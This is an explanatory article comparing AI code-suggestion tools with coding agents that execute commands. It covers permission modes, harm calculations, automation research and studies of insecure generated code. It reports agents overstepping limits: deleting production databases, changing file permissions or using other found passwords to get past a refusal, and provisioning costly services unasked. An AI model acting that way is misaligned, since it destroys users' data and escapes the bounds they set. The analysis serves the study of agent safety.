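# From insecure code suggestions to destructive commands run by coding agents

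## How code suggestion tools and coding agents work

AI coding tools are programs that write or change software using a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code. Early tools only suggested code, which the developer could accept or reject. Many current tools act on their own suggestions by editing files, running commands, querying databases and deploying new versions of a program. Models make mistakes in both cases, but a mistaken command may take effect before anyone reads it. It is hard to say how much this adds to the harm, because the best-known failures of tools that suggest code involve insecure code, while those of tools that act involve deleted data.

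The shift from code suggestions to coding agents took about five years. On 29 June 2021 the code-hosting company GitHub (2021) announced a technical preview of Copilot, which suggested whole lines or entire functions as the developer typed. The suggestions came from Codex, a model by OpenAI, which has since reused the name for a coding agent. In March 2025, 2.5 times as many users of Cursor, a code editor built around AI, still used this kind of suggestion, called tab completion, as used agents (InfoQ, 2026). According to a daily.dev summary of a later post by Cursor's chief executive, agent users outnumbered tab completion users two to one. Cursor's founders, Truell and Asif, write in *Meet the new Cursor* that within a year their company went from editing files by hand to having agents write most of its code. These figures come from one vendor, whose customers probably adopt agents sooner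 than most developers do, but Copilot now includes an agent too.

### Autocomplete

As the developer types, the tool collects the code around the cursor, adds snippets from other files open in the editor, and sends them to the model as a prompt. The model returns a suggestion, which may be the rest of the line, a whole function or, in newer versions, an edit elsewhere in the code, including a deletion. According to GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot's inline suggestions, filters screen the result for harmful content and insecure code before the developer sees it. A completion appears as dimmed text at the cursor, and the developer can accept all or part of it or, as Microsoft's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code* describes, keep typing. The suggestion doesn't change the file unless the developer accepts it.

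In this arrangement, the model cannot save a file or run a program, and it receives no results to act on. The same is true of a chat assistant that proposes a command for the developer to paste into a terminal. The word *suggestion* therefore covers both code and commands that have no effect until a person accepts or runs them.

An accepted line is at first only in a file on the developer's own machine, so it doesn't yet affect the people who use the program. The developer usually tries it out, then records the change in a version control system such as git, which keeps the earlier versions. On a team, the developer then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared code, and a colleague reads it. Automated tests run the program on prepared inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Then somebody deploys the change, which means installing the new version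 on the machines that serve users.

Many projects skip some of these steps, and a hurried reviewer may approve a change without checking it carefully. GitHub leaves it to users to review and test suggestions. Some errors are also easier to catch than others. Developers usually notice a crash right away, but a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use, may pass every test because the code does what the developer wanted. The vulnerability does harm only when someone exploits it after the code is in use.

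### The agent loop

In a coding agent the model still produces only text. The difference lies in the program around it, which treats some of that text as instructions and carries them out. Anthropic, the developer of the agent Claude Code, documents the cycle in detail, and in outline it runs like this:

1. The program sends the model the user's request, any standing instructions, a list of available tools and the conversation so far.
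2. The model replies with text, with one or more tool calls, or with both. A tool call is a structured request, for example to read a certain file or run a certain command.
3. The program checks each call against the permission settings and, if they allow it, executes the call.
4. The program adds the result to the conversation and sends it back to the model, which chooses the next call.
5. When the model replies without a tool call, the loop ends and the user gets the final answer.

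In Anthropic's example, a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in one file. On the first turn, the agent runs the test suite and gets three failures. On the second, it reads the file and its tests. On the third, it edits the file and reruns the tests, and all three pass. On the fourth, it reports back. The user never mentioned running anything. Larger jobs can chain dozens of tool calls.

An agent uses the result of each step to choose the next, so it can notice a failed step and correct it. It can also look for a way around an obstacle. When the settings block a tool call, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it cannot continue. The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so in long sessions the program replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. The summary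 may omit an early instruction, such as one to leave the database alone.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) calls the shift from suggestion to execution the primary source of the safety failures it studies, because an error can change code, configuration or infrastructure before a person steps in. The mechanism is clear, but the paper offers this claim as background to a collection of incident reports, which alone cannot show how much of the harm would have happened anyway with a person typing the commands.

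### What an agent can reach

Most coding agents have access to a shell, the text interface for giving commands to the operating system. According to Anthropic, this lets the agent do anything the user can do from the command line, including running build tools, package managers and scripts.

What those commands can do to other systems depends on the credentials the agent can use, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that those systems accept as proof of permission. A database credential often sits in a configuration file inside the project, because the program needs it to connect. An agent that can run the program can therefore act on the database even if nobody meant to give it that right. A cloud token gives access to an account with a hosting provider, and may allow the holder to create or delete whole servers, disks and databases. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*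 advises users to give agents credentials with only the permissions the task requires. For a database, that could mean an account that can read and edit rows but not delete tables.

Software teams normally run several copies of the same system. The production environment has real users and real data. A test environment is a copy with disposable data, where developers can break things without harming real users or data. The code in the two may be identical, and a single line of configuration can determine which database a command acts on.

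A backup is a copy of data used to restore it after a loss. It is only useful if whatever destroyed the original could not also destroy the copy. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes three cases in which agents deleted production data, and in each the data was recovered from a layer the agent could not reach. Agents also have their own undo function, but it is limited. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it and can restore the old contents, but Anthropic warns that it cannot undo changes to databases and deployments.

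A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a command can access, regardless of what the model outputs. An agent's *reach* is everything its permissions and credentials allow it to change within its sandbox, if it has one.

### Permission settings

The rules for when an agent must stop and ask are separate from the limits on its reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the guide for the present-day Codex, describes two layers. The sandbox mode determines what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it needs a person's consent. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* makes the same division for Copilot in the Visual Studio Code editor. The agent requests consent through an approval prompt, which pauses its work until the user allows or refuses one action.

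All three major products offer a range from close supervision to none, though the steps do not match exactly.

| | Claude Code | Copilot in VS Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before most edits and commands | Manual | Manual | Read-only, with approval on request |
| A second model reviews actions in the user's place | Auto | Assisted | Auto-review |
| Runs nearly everything without asking | Bypass permissions | Allow all, or Autopilot | Full access |
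| Usual starting point | Auto | Manual | Free inside the project folder, asks before leaving it or using the network |

Claude Code also has intermediate settings. It can accept file edits automatically but still ask before running most commands, or it can refuse any action the user has not approved beforehand, which suits unattended runs.

Supervising an agent closely is tedious. When Visual Studio Magazine (2026) tested Copilot's ask-first setting, the agent stopped for approval nine times in one test and 13 times in another, including for routine word counts. Under the two looser settings, it wrote files and ran terminal commands without asking for approval. The loosest, Autopilot, was new in spring 2026. GitHub (2026) describes it as a mode in which agents approve their own actions, retry after errors and keep working until the task is complete.

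As a compromise, vendors have a second model review the agent's actions. Interactive sessions in recent versions of Claude Code start in this mode unless the user or the organisation has chosen otherwise. According to Anthropic, the reviewing model by default blocks production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage, commands that tear down infrastructure and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, among many other actions. Anthropic cautions that this review does not guarantee safety. Commands that the user has approved in advance through a narrow rule generally skip it. One example Anthropic gives of a command worth approving in advance is "npm test", which runs a JavaScript project's test suite.

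### One test run, with and without execution rights

Running tests is usually safe for a coding agent, but it can destroy data if the tests use the production database. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) built a small project with this flaw, modelled on the deletion of a production database by an agent from the company Replit in July 2025. A user complains that the executive search in a demo application is broken. Because tests need data in a known state, the test suite's setup routine recreates the table of executives each time it runs. It does so in the database named in the configuration file, which the preview, test and production environments all share, as the project's README explains. Running the tests therefore erases the 1,206 records in the production table.

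Suppose the developer has a tool that can only make suggestions. The model suggests a correct fix for the line, then suggests running the tests with "make test" to check it. The second suggestion is a serious mistake because the tests write to a shared database, but it has no effect unless the developer runs the command. The developer may remember the shared database or check the configuration first, but may also run the command without checking, and the tests would then delete the rows.

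People did this long before there were coding agents. In a 2009 bug report to the project-management program Redmine, a user describes forgetting the name of an update command and running the general one, "rake", hoping for help text. The default action ran the tests and wiped the production database, though the user had a backup. A Redmine developer answered that this happens only if tests and production share a database, which the user thought was probably not unusual. In *Rake Test / PostgreSQL database ownership*, Rilindo asked other programmers whether a test run should delete and create databases at all. The reply was that testing is about creating and destroying data, and that tests should have a separate database.

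The same model could instead have execution rights, meaning permissions and credentials that let it change files, data or running systems without a person carrying out the step. It would then edit the faulty line and, as in Anthropic's example, run the tests to check its fix. The setup routine would wipe the production table. The tests could well pass anyway, and the model would then receive a result that looks like success.

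An approval prompt might not have helped much. It would have shown "make test", which gives no hint of a deletion, and a user who had approved test runs in advance would have seen no prompt. A reviewing model could also miss the deletion. According to Anthropic, Claude Code leaves out the results of earlier tool calls when it sends requests to its reviewer, so the reviewer would not receive a warning that the agent had read in the README. Limiting what the agent can access works better here. With the network off, as it is by default in Codex, the tests could not have connected to a database on another machine, although a database file inside the project folder would still have been exposed. A separate test database would have made the command harmless, whoever ran it.

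In both versions, a valid action is applied to the wrong database, and the only difference is whether the tool is allowed to carry it out. Very little of the available evidence isolates that difference so clearly. The evidence on suggestions comes mostly from experiments with models and developers and from searches for AI-written flaws in released software. The evidence on agents comes mostly from incident reports, catalogues of those reports, and records of what deployed agents do and what users approve. A smaller group of experiments, including the tests Wang and colleagues ran on this project, keeps the task fixed and changes the agent's permissions or surroundings.

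## How the same error leads to different harm with and without execution rights

In the demo project with the shared database, the suggestion tool and the agent differed only in execution rights. Most other comparisons between suggestion tools and agents also change the type of error, so nobody can tell whether the execution rights or the type of error made the harm larger.

One way to separate the effect of a model's error from the effect of execution rights is to trace each loss back through its causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) traces incidents to system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as the tools an agent can use, and cognitive errors such as misunderstanding a request. A model can therefore make the same cognitive error in two contexts, one in which a developer has to act on it and one in which an agent acts by itself.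 The difference in harm between the two is the effect of execution rights.

### A worked example

Suppose a model makes 10,000 errors of each of two types in each context. The first type is insecure code. The second is a wrong-target error, which is a valid command applied to the wrong database, path, environment or account. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Type of error | A developer acts on the suggestion | An agent acts |
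|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.30 accepted × 0.5 passes review × 0.5 deployed × 0.02 exploited = 0.0015, or 15 harms | 0.5 deployed × 0.02 exploited = 0.01, or 100 harms |
| Wrong-target command | 0.05 destructive × 0.05 run unnoticed × 0.1 without usable backup = 0.00025, or 2.5 harms | 0.05 destructive × 0.5 not stopped × 0.1 without usable backup = 0.0025, or 25 harms |

Insecure code counts as causing harm when attackers exploit the flaw, and a wrong-target command does when it causes a loss of data with no usable backup. Only one wrong-target command in 20 is destructive here, since many only read from the wrong database. A developer who receives a destructive command as a suggestion overlooks the mistake and runs it 5% of the time. When an agent issues the same command, an approval prompt, a reviewing model or a sandbox stops it half the time.

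In this example, execution rights multiply the harm from insecure code by 6.7 and the harm from wrong-target commands by ten. Someone who knew only the best-publicised failures would compare insecure suggestions (15 harms) with wrong-target commands run by agents (25) and conclude that execution rights make things only about 1.7 times worse. This understates the effect because wrong-target commands do less harm than insecure code, whether a person or an agent acts. Among suggestions, insecure code does six times as much harm, so the tenfold increase for wrong-target commands is divided by six, which gives about 1.7.

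Better backups make the same comparison misleading in the opposite direction. If the backups require separate credentials, the chance of having no usable copy might fall from 0.1 to 0.01. The agents' wrong-target commands would then cause 2.5 harms, and agents would look six times safer than suggestion tools. But the same backups protect a developer who runs the wrong command, reducing the harm in that case to 0.25, so execution rights still multiply the harm by ten. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) relates a practitioner's account of an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds. The backups were lost too, because the same credentials opened both the database and the backup store.

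Any factor that is equal in both contexts cancels out of the multiplier. For insecure code, the multiplier is 1 / (0.30 × 0.5), or about 6.7, the inverse of the share that gets past the developer and the reviewer. A researcher could estimate it without knowing how often attackers exploit flaws, provided attackers are equally likely to exploit flaws shipped by agents and by developers. Execution rights therefore matter most where people check carefully. If developers accepted 95% of insecure suggestions and reviewers passed 90% of those, the multiplier would be only about 1.2. Experiments have measured how often models suggest vulnerable code and how often developers accept it, so this part of the theory can use measured figures instead of invented ones.

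The example is a hypothesis and could be wrong in several ways. Many agents' code still goes through review, which would reduce the 100 harms to 50. The probabilities may also depend on each other, so simply multiplying them could give the wrong result. For example, a developer who accepts code without reading it may work in a team that does little review. The example also counts harm per error. An agent that runs tests may correct some of its mistakes before they cause harm, but it also takes many more steps than a tool that completes a line, so harm per task could rise by more or less than harm per error.

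### What the counts leave out

A vulnerability remains open to attack for as long as the code is in use. If attackers exploit it at a constant rate λ, the probability that they have done so by time t is

1 − e^(−λt)

The invented probability of 0.02 must refer to a period of time. If that period is one year, λ is about 0.0202 per year, and the probability is 0.0017 after one month and 0.096 after five years. Of the 10,000 insecure suggestions, 750 reach deployment, and they lead to 1.3 harms in the first month, 15 in the first year and 72 in five years. The agents' wrong-target commands cause 25 harms as soon as they run. A six-month study of both would therefore find more than three times as many harms from the commands as from the suggestions, while a study longer than about 20 months would find more harms from the suggestions.

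The delay also gives developers time to repair the code. If they find and fix flaws at a constant rate μ, the chance that an attack comes first is λ / (λ + μ). With an average repair time of one month, that is 0.0017, less than a tenth of the chance for a flaw that stays open all year. Real attack rates are not constant, and publishing a flaw can raise them suddenly. Even so, a deletion gives developers no comparable time to act. Once the command has run, only protections already in place can help.

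Agents can also do damage that builds up slowly. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and created duplicate services, without warning the developer about the cost. Because nothing broke, the developer didn't discover the mistake until six months later, from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

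Exploitation requires an attacker who finds the flaw and has a reason to use it. Attackers may never exploit a flaw in a script that runs on one office computer, but they will probably exploit one in a public login page. The rate λ therefore depends on the product and on what it protects, and an average across all vulnerable code would describe few real programs well. A wrong-target command does harm without an attacker, so it can destroy an obscure company's data as easily as a bank's.

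The losses also tend to fall on different people. A deletion usually hurts the user or company that gave the agent access, though it may also hurt their customers. An exploited flaw often hurts people who use the finished product and had no say in how it was written. This probably affects what gets reported, because a developer whose database has vanished knows at once that something happened and which tool did it, while the victim of a data theft may never learn that the vulnerable line came from a model.

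Neither kind of harm is always easier to reverse. A good backup can undo a deletion almost completely, though with some downtime. Developers can remove a vulnerability in minutes, but once attackers have copied a customer's medical records, no backup will help. This is why the factor for usable backups belongs only in the bottom row of the table.

Two sources of harm can also have the same average loss but very different worst cases, because they differ in their *harm distribution*, which is how often losses of each size occur. Suppose 1,000 products each contain a different flaw, and each flaw has a 2% chance of being exploited in a year. Attackers will hit about 20 of the products a year, and hardly ever more than 40. Now suppose all 1,000 contain the same flaw because their developers accepted the same suggestion, and each year there is a 2% chance that someone writes an exploit that works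 on every copy. The average is still 20 a year, but in 98% of years nothing happens, and in the others all 1,000 products are open to the same attack.

A single deletion can destroy only what the agent can access. Narrower credentials reduce that access, but a warning in the prompt does not, as Jarmak points out. By contrast, when a developer accepts flawed code, the developer's permissions do not limit how many products end up containing the flaw.

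The cap can still be very high. An administrator's token at a hosting company might cover thousands of customers, and an agent that finds more credentials can extend its reach. The cap also applies to one agent at a time, so a fault in a popular model could cause the same deletion at many companies in the same week. The cap comes from the type of error, because an agent with the right to publish software can spread a flaw as widely as any developer, and faster, with the same open-ended worst case.

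The type of error also determines whether harm depends on an attacker and comes only after a long delay. Execution rights shorten the time before an error takes effect. An agent can immediately run a wrong command that a developer might otherwise have read in a chat window before running it, and insecure code that might have waited days for review can reach production within an hour.

### Which errors are the same?

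The example assumes that suggestion tools and agents make the same errors, and some errors do occur in both. A model can invent the name of a software package, get a file path wrong or write a database query that attackers can manipulate, whether it is completing a line or working through a long task. Al Hasan and Biswas's taxonomy classifies these errors as package hallucination, environment hallucination and insecure practices, respectively.

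Even an invented package name can have different consequences when a model runs commands and sees the results. If an agent tries to install a package that does not exist, the installation fails and the model can correct the name. If the model only suggests the package, the developer discovers the error. But if an attacker has registered a malicious package under the invented name, the agent's installation succeeds and runs the attacker's code.

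Other errors depend on feedback, which a completion tool never receives. An agent whose edit fails because a file is read-only may change the file's permissions and try again. If a server rejects the agent's password, the agent may use another one it finds in a nearby file. A user of a chat assistant could produce the same sequence by pasting each error message back into the chat, but would see every proposed workaround before running it.

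Many of these workarounds are examples of *overeager* behaviour. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, define this as surprising, sometimes reckless action that goes beyond what a reasonable user would expect while the model pursues the user's goals. They distinguish it from sabotage, in which the model pursues a goal of its own. Their tests set up opportunities for overeager behaviour, but about seven in ten sessions got the lowest possible score for how far the agent exceeded its mandate. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes the behaviour as an authorisation problem. Users rarely list everything that is off-limits, so the agent has to infer the boundaries of the task from context, and it can get them wrong even when the request is harmless and nobody is attacking the system.

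The suggestion tool would have made none of these errors, so there is no multiplier to calculate for them, and they add to the agent's error count. An estimate based only on errors that both kinds of tool make would correctly measure how the harm from those errors changes, but it would understate the harm of moving from a suggestion tool to an agent.

The loop and the execution rights usually come together, but an experimenter can separate them by running the same agent on the same task twice, once with credentials for a system that matters and once with a disposable copy. The agent would see the same results and have the same chances to persist, and only the consequences would differ.

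### Research on stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing that action. Each stage can be anything from fully manual to fully automatic. A tool that explains an error message automates analysis. A code suggestion automates much of the selection but leaves implementation to the developer, while a coding agent automates implementation as well.

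In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from less to more automated and correlated that ranking with the ranking of people's performance. More automation was associated with better performance when the automation worked (a correlation of 0.51), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). It was also associated with a lower workload and a poorer grasp of what the system was doing. This trade-off is usually called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall.

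The trade-off was steepest in six experiments in which the automation went from helping people analyse a situation to choosing the action for them. In those experiments, the correlations were 0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. Code suggestion tools already choose an action, as agents do, so the result bears more directly on the move from writing code oneself to accepting suggestions than on the later move to letting an agent run them.

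The experiments also studied a different kind of failure, in which the automation stopped working and a person took over. An agent that deletes a database is still working, and it has already done the damage by the time anyone takes over. The closest match to the experiments is the repair afterwards, when a developer who watched an agent make 40 changes without following them closely may struggle to work out what it did and what is missing. The meta-analysis gives some reason to expect this, though none of its experiments involved programming.

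Researchers also dispute whether the effect holds for professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning note that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students, and they found little support for the predicted pattern in those four. They then looked for the trade-off among expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator and reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) that they did not find it. The operators' awareness of the situation improved with more automation.

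Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the simulator study had tested the wrong failure, because a valve in the plant stuck while the automated system guiding the operators kept working. They also noted that the study had only eight crews in each group and that the operators' own ratings fit the trade-off. The objection about the valve seems right, because the lumberjack effect concerns mistakes and breakdowns in the automation itself. But it only removes a piece of evidence against the effect. Wickens and colleagues concede that it is still unclear whether the effect applies to complex work, and a software team with its own backups, logs and habits is a complex workplace.

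### Ordinary access control or a different kind of failure?

If agents do turn out to cause more harm than suggestion tools from the same errors, the reason may have little to do with AI. Any program or person with the password to a production database can destroy it, as the Redmine user did in 2009. The standard remedy is to limit credentials, as Microsoft recommends for agents. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), most current agents instead receive every permission a tool offers, such as write access to the entire file system when the task concerns a few files.

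On this view, the quality of the model is secondary. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a perfectly aligned model can still carry out a dangerous action if the surrounding system does not prevent it, while a hijacked model achieves nothing if the system blocks its actions. The resources at stake are ordinary, such as files, processes, network connections and credentials. Amazon has defended its own coding tool on similar grounds.

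On the rival reading, removing the human step creates a different kind of failure. A person who copies a command into a terminal may know things that the permissions don't reflect, such as that the folder named "old" holds the only copy of something. Permissions are a poor substitute for this knowledge. An agent that cleans up temporary files needs the right to delete files, and that right also covers a user's old configuration if it is in the same folder. The review of execution security acknowledges part of this when it notes that fixed rules, which are designed for predictable environments, don't suit agents that take instructions in everyday language well.

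Both sides can cite the *confused deputy*, an old problem in computer security in which a program with broad privileges misuses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. Supporters of the access-control reading can point to the problem's age, while the other side can point to *From Thinker to Society* (2026), which argues that agents greatly amplify the problem because they control tools directly. The comparison is imperfect because the deputy in the classic problem serves someone else's purpose, whereas an agent that wipes the wrong database was trying to help its own user.

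If agents are an ordinary access-control problem, a person, a script and an agent that issue the same command with the same credentials will do the same damage, and narrower permissions will prevent most of the harm whatever the model. If removing the human step between suggestion and execution matters in its own right, agents will take unwanted actions that a competent person with the same permissions would not, and some of that harm will remain even when agents have only the permissions the task needs. An experiment that varies only the permissions can show how much harm narrower permissions prevent. To find out whether the remaining harm is specific to agents, researchers would also have to give people the same tasks and permissions.

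Both readings could be partly true. Permissions limit how much an agent can destroy, so the access-control reading seems hard to dispute on that point. But they have much less bearing on how often an agent will misuse a permission it needs.

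## Experiments on insecure suggestions and on the developers who receive them

In the worked example, the effect of execution rights on insecure code depended on the share of flawed suggestions that gets past the developer and the reviewer. In one kind of experiment relevant to that share, researchers give a model a coding task and check the result for vulnerabilities, with no developer present. In the other, they compare people who program with an assistant to people who program without one. Most experiments are of the first kind, which can measure how often models write vulnerable code but not how developers respond to it.

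### The first test of Copilot

In August 2021, two months after GitHub announced Copilot, researchers from New York University and the University of Calgary tested how often it suggested vulnerable code (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021, *Asleep at the Keyboard?*). They started from the annual list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses from MITRE, an American non-profit. They left out seven, mostly because nobody could judge them from a single file. For each of the other 18, they wrote three scenarios, each a short unfinished program for Copilot to complete. The program did not contain the weakness, but a careless completion would introduce it. The researchers requested up to 25 completions per scenario, then discarded duplicates and code that would not compile.

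They added 35 scenarios to these 54: 17 versions of one database task, with small changes to the wording or the surrounding code, and 18 tasks in Verilog, a language for designing circuits. The 89 scenarios produced 1,689 programs, and about 40% of them were vulnerable.

The researchers scanned most of the Python and C programs with CodeQL, a GitHub tool that searches code for known patterns of flaws, such as text from a web form that reaches a database command unchecked. They read the rest themselves, including all the Verilog. They checked each program only for the weakness its scenario was about, so a program with some other flaw counted as safe, as did code that broke off before the dangerous step. They also did not check whether the programs did what the prompts asked, so some of the vulnerable ones may have been programs a developer would have thrown away because they didn't work.

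In one of the C scenarios, Copilot had to complete a program that generates three random numbers and turns them into text. Its top suggestion set aside 32 characters of memory for each number and wrote the text there with "sprintf", a function that does not check whether the text fits. A number of this type can take up to 47 characters, plus one to mark the end. Text that does not fit would overwrite neighbouring memory, which can crash the program or, in the worst case, let an attacker run code on the machine. Nine of the 19 distinct suggestions for this scenario had the flaw.

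The overflow is very unlikely in this program, though, because on a typical computer the random number function returns at most 2,147,483,647, which takes 17 characters in this format. The code would become dangerous if a developer reused it for larger numbers. Pearce and colleagues did not consider whether anyone could exploit the weaknesses they counted, so their 40% includes badly written code like this that is harmless in its original program.

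Half of the C programs in the main set were vulnerable, against 38% of the Python programs. The rate varied even more with the task. Copilot did well at preventing cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script into a page that other people view. About 19% of those programs were vulnerable, and none of the top-ranked suggestions were. It did badly at preventing path traversal, in which a user enters a file name such as "../passwords" to reach files outside the permitted folder. Of those programs, 60% were vulnerable, including every top-ranked suggestion. Across the whole study, the top-ranked suggestions were vulnerable about as often as the rest.

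The surrounding code also affected the security of the suggestions. In the database task, six of 25 completions were open to SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. When the researchers added a securely written database function elsewhere in the file, none of 18 completions had the flaw, compared with 17 of 18 when they added an insecure one instead. The samples are small, but the difference is very large and fits how such models work, since they continue a text in the style in which it began. A team with careless code would therefore get worse suggestions, and is probably also less likely to catch them.

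### The replication

Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, repeated the main Python scenarios with a newer version of Copilot. They found the weakness in 112 of 411 suggestions, or 27%, and give the original study's rate as 36.5%. The original study counted 219 of 571, or 38.4%. The two figures for the original study differ because the replication's table lists one flawed suggestion instead of 11 for a scenario about passwords.

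Copilot changed between the original study and the replication. In February 2023 GitHub announced an AI-based filter that targets common insecure patterns, including SQL injection, path traversal and passwords written directly into the code. The measurement also changed. The replication used a newer version of CodeQL, and two of the original study's custom searches no longer worked with it. The replication also removed duplicates more strictly, counting suggestions that differed only in names and comments as the same. This can raise or lower the rate, because a solution that Copilot offers 20 times under different variable names now counts once, whether or not it is secure.

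Despite the overall drop from 38% to 27%, the results for individual weaknesses don't support a general improvement. Hard-coded passwords fell from 23 of 65 suggestions to none of 47, although Majdinasab and colleagues attribute part of this to the new version of CodeQL. Insecure storage of users' passwords fell from 40 of 61 to three of 46, but in one of the three scenarios most of the new solutions contained errors, and the researchers marked them as not vulnerable. Unsafe loading of untrusted data, which GitHub did not mention when it announced its filter, rose from 20 of 68 to 35 of 57. Copilot probably did become safer against the weaknesses the filter targeted.

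### Results from 2025 and 2026

The longest series of tests since then comes from Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Its 2025 report covered more than 100 models and 80 tasks, each of which could be solved in a secure or an insecure way. The models chose the insecure way 45% of the time, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) gives an average pass rate of 56%. That means 44% of the outputs failed, nearly the same average as a year earlier, even though almost all of them were free of syntax errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 68%, and six of the 11 models in the latest round scored between 50% and 53%.

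The average can stay flat while some models improve. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, did best in these tests. Digitalisation World's *Why LLMs are plateauing*, an article by a Veracode officer, puts OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models at 70% or more, against 52% for the version that answers directly. Veracode's averages for reasoning and non-reasoning models are much closer, at 56% and 51%. Veracode also gives averages of 51% for coding models and 52% for general-purpose models. These cannot combine to 56%, so the headline figure must come from a different set of models.

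The average also depends heavily on which flaws a test includes. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, models avoided SQL injection 83% of the time and weak encryption 87% of the time. They avoided cross-site scripting only 15% of the time, and log injection, in which an attacker forges entries in a program's records, only 12%. The same models would average about 85% on a test of only the first two flaws and about 14% on a test of only the last two. Pass rates also varied by programming language, from 63% in Python to 30% in Java.

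Smaller studies from 2026 also find many flaws, but each counts something different. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) gave ten of the replication's scenarios to newer models and translated the scenarios into three more languages. GPT-5 wrote flawed code in 63% of the Python samples, 90% of the JavaScript, 70% of the Java and 40% of the Go. These rates don't show a decline in security from Copilot's 27% in 2023, because the earlier studies counted only the weakness that a scenario was about, while Jahromi and colleagues counted every weakness they found. For example, none of the samples for their scenario about dangerous file uploads had that weakness, but many had a different one. They also counted placeholders such as "yourpassword" as passwords in the code, although a developer would have to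 replace them before the program could connect to anything.

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) measured how often the first draft of a Python program was clean, meaning that neither CodeQL nor a second scanner, Bandit, found anything. On 26 security-sensitive prompts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a clean draft 54% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 47%, Sonnet 5 35% and Haiku 4.5 31%. Sonnet 5 did worse than Sonnet 4.6, so a newer model from the same family is not always safer.

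Scanners can miss flaws, in which case all these rates would be too low. In *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026), the founders of the security company Cobalt AI used a different method. Their software translates a suspicious line of code into a formula, and a program called a solver searches for input values that satisfy the formula and so trigger the fault. A typical case is a C program that reserves memory for n items by multiplying n by the size of one item. If n is large enough, the product wraps round to a small number, the program reserves too little memory, and later writes overflow it. The software flagged 55.8% of 3,500 programs from seven models, and the solver found a triggering input in 1,055 cases. In an earlier, smaller run, CodeQL found none of 90 flaws that the solver had proved this way.

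However, the proof shows only that some value of n causes the overflow, not that an attacker can choose n. If an earlier line limits n to 100, the fault can never occur. Blain and Noiseux tested seven of the findings by feeding the programs suitable inputs, and six of the seven faults occurred. Seven hand-picked cases are weak evidence about the other thousand, and the company has an interest in showing that its detector finds what others miss. Still, the result for CodeQL is a good reason not to treat a clean scan as proof of safe code, particularly in C. Pearce and colleagues had already noted that CodeQL is poor at working out the size of memory buffers.

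Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked three chatbots for three office scripts each and had Claude Code review the nine scripts. Every script had vulnerabilities, and the three chatbots had nearly the same results. The study adds little, however, because the prompt told Claude Code to list no more than five problems per script, and it listed the maximum of 45. The study therefore could not have detected a difference between the chatbots in the number of flaws.

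### Features written by agents

The early completions were a few lines long. Newer benchmarks test whole programs or features by running them and then attacking them. *BaxBench* (2025) has models write 28 small server applications in various programming frameworks, for 392 tasks in all. It checks each application with ordinary tests and then attacks it with prepared exploits. A successful attack is better evidence of a vulnerability than a pattern in the code, because it shows that the flaw can be exploited.

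*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 features from real open-source Python projects. Vibe coding means describing a goal to an AI and barely reading the code it returns. A human programmer had originally written each feature with a vulnerability, which the project later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description of what it should do, with only a general reminder to think of security. They then ran one set of tests for whether the feature worked and another for the vulnerability.

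SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the most working features, succeeding in 57% of the tasks, but the feature was also secure in only 11.8% of the tasks. About 84 of its 106 working features were vulnerable. One of these was a function in the web framework Django that checks a password against the stored one. If an account has no usable password, the secure version still runs a check so that the response takes as long as usual, but the agent's version returned immediately. An attacker who times the responses can work out which usernames exist and then target those people. An ordinary test would not catch this flaw because the function always gives the right answer.

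These agents could run and revise their code before submitting it, but this evidence suggests they fix far fewer of their security errors than of the errors that stop a program from working.

Telling the agent what to watch out for helped only a little. When Zhao and colleagues named the type of weakness each task involved, the share of features that were both working and secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%. When they had the agent first pick the likely weaknesses from a list, that share was 14.5%, but the share of working features fell from 57% to 50% because the agent broke some features in being more careful.

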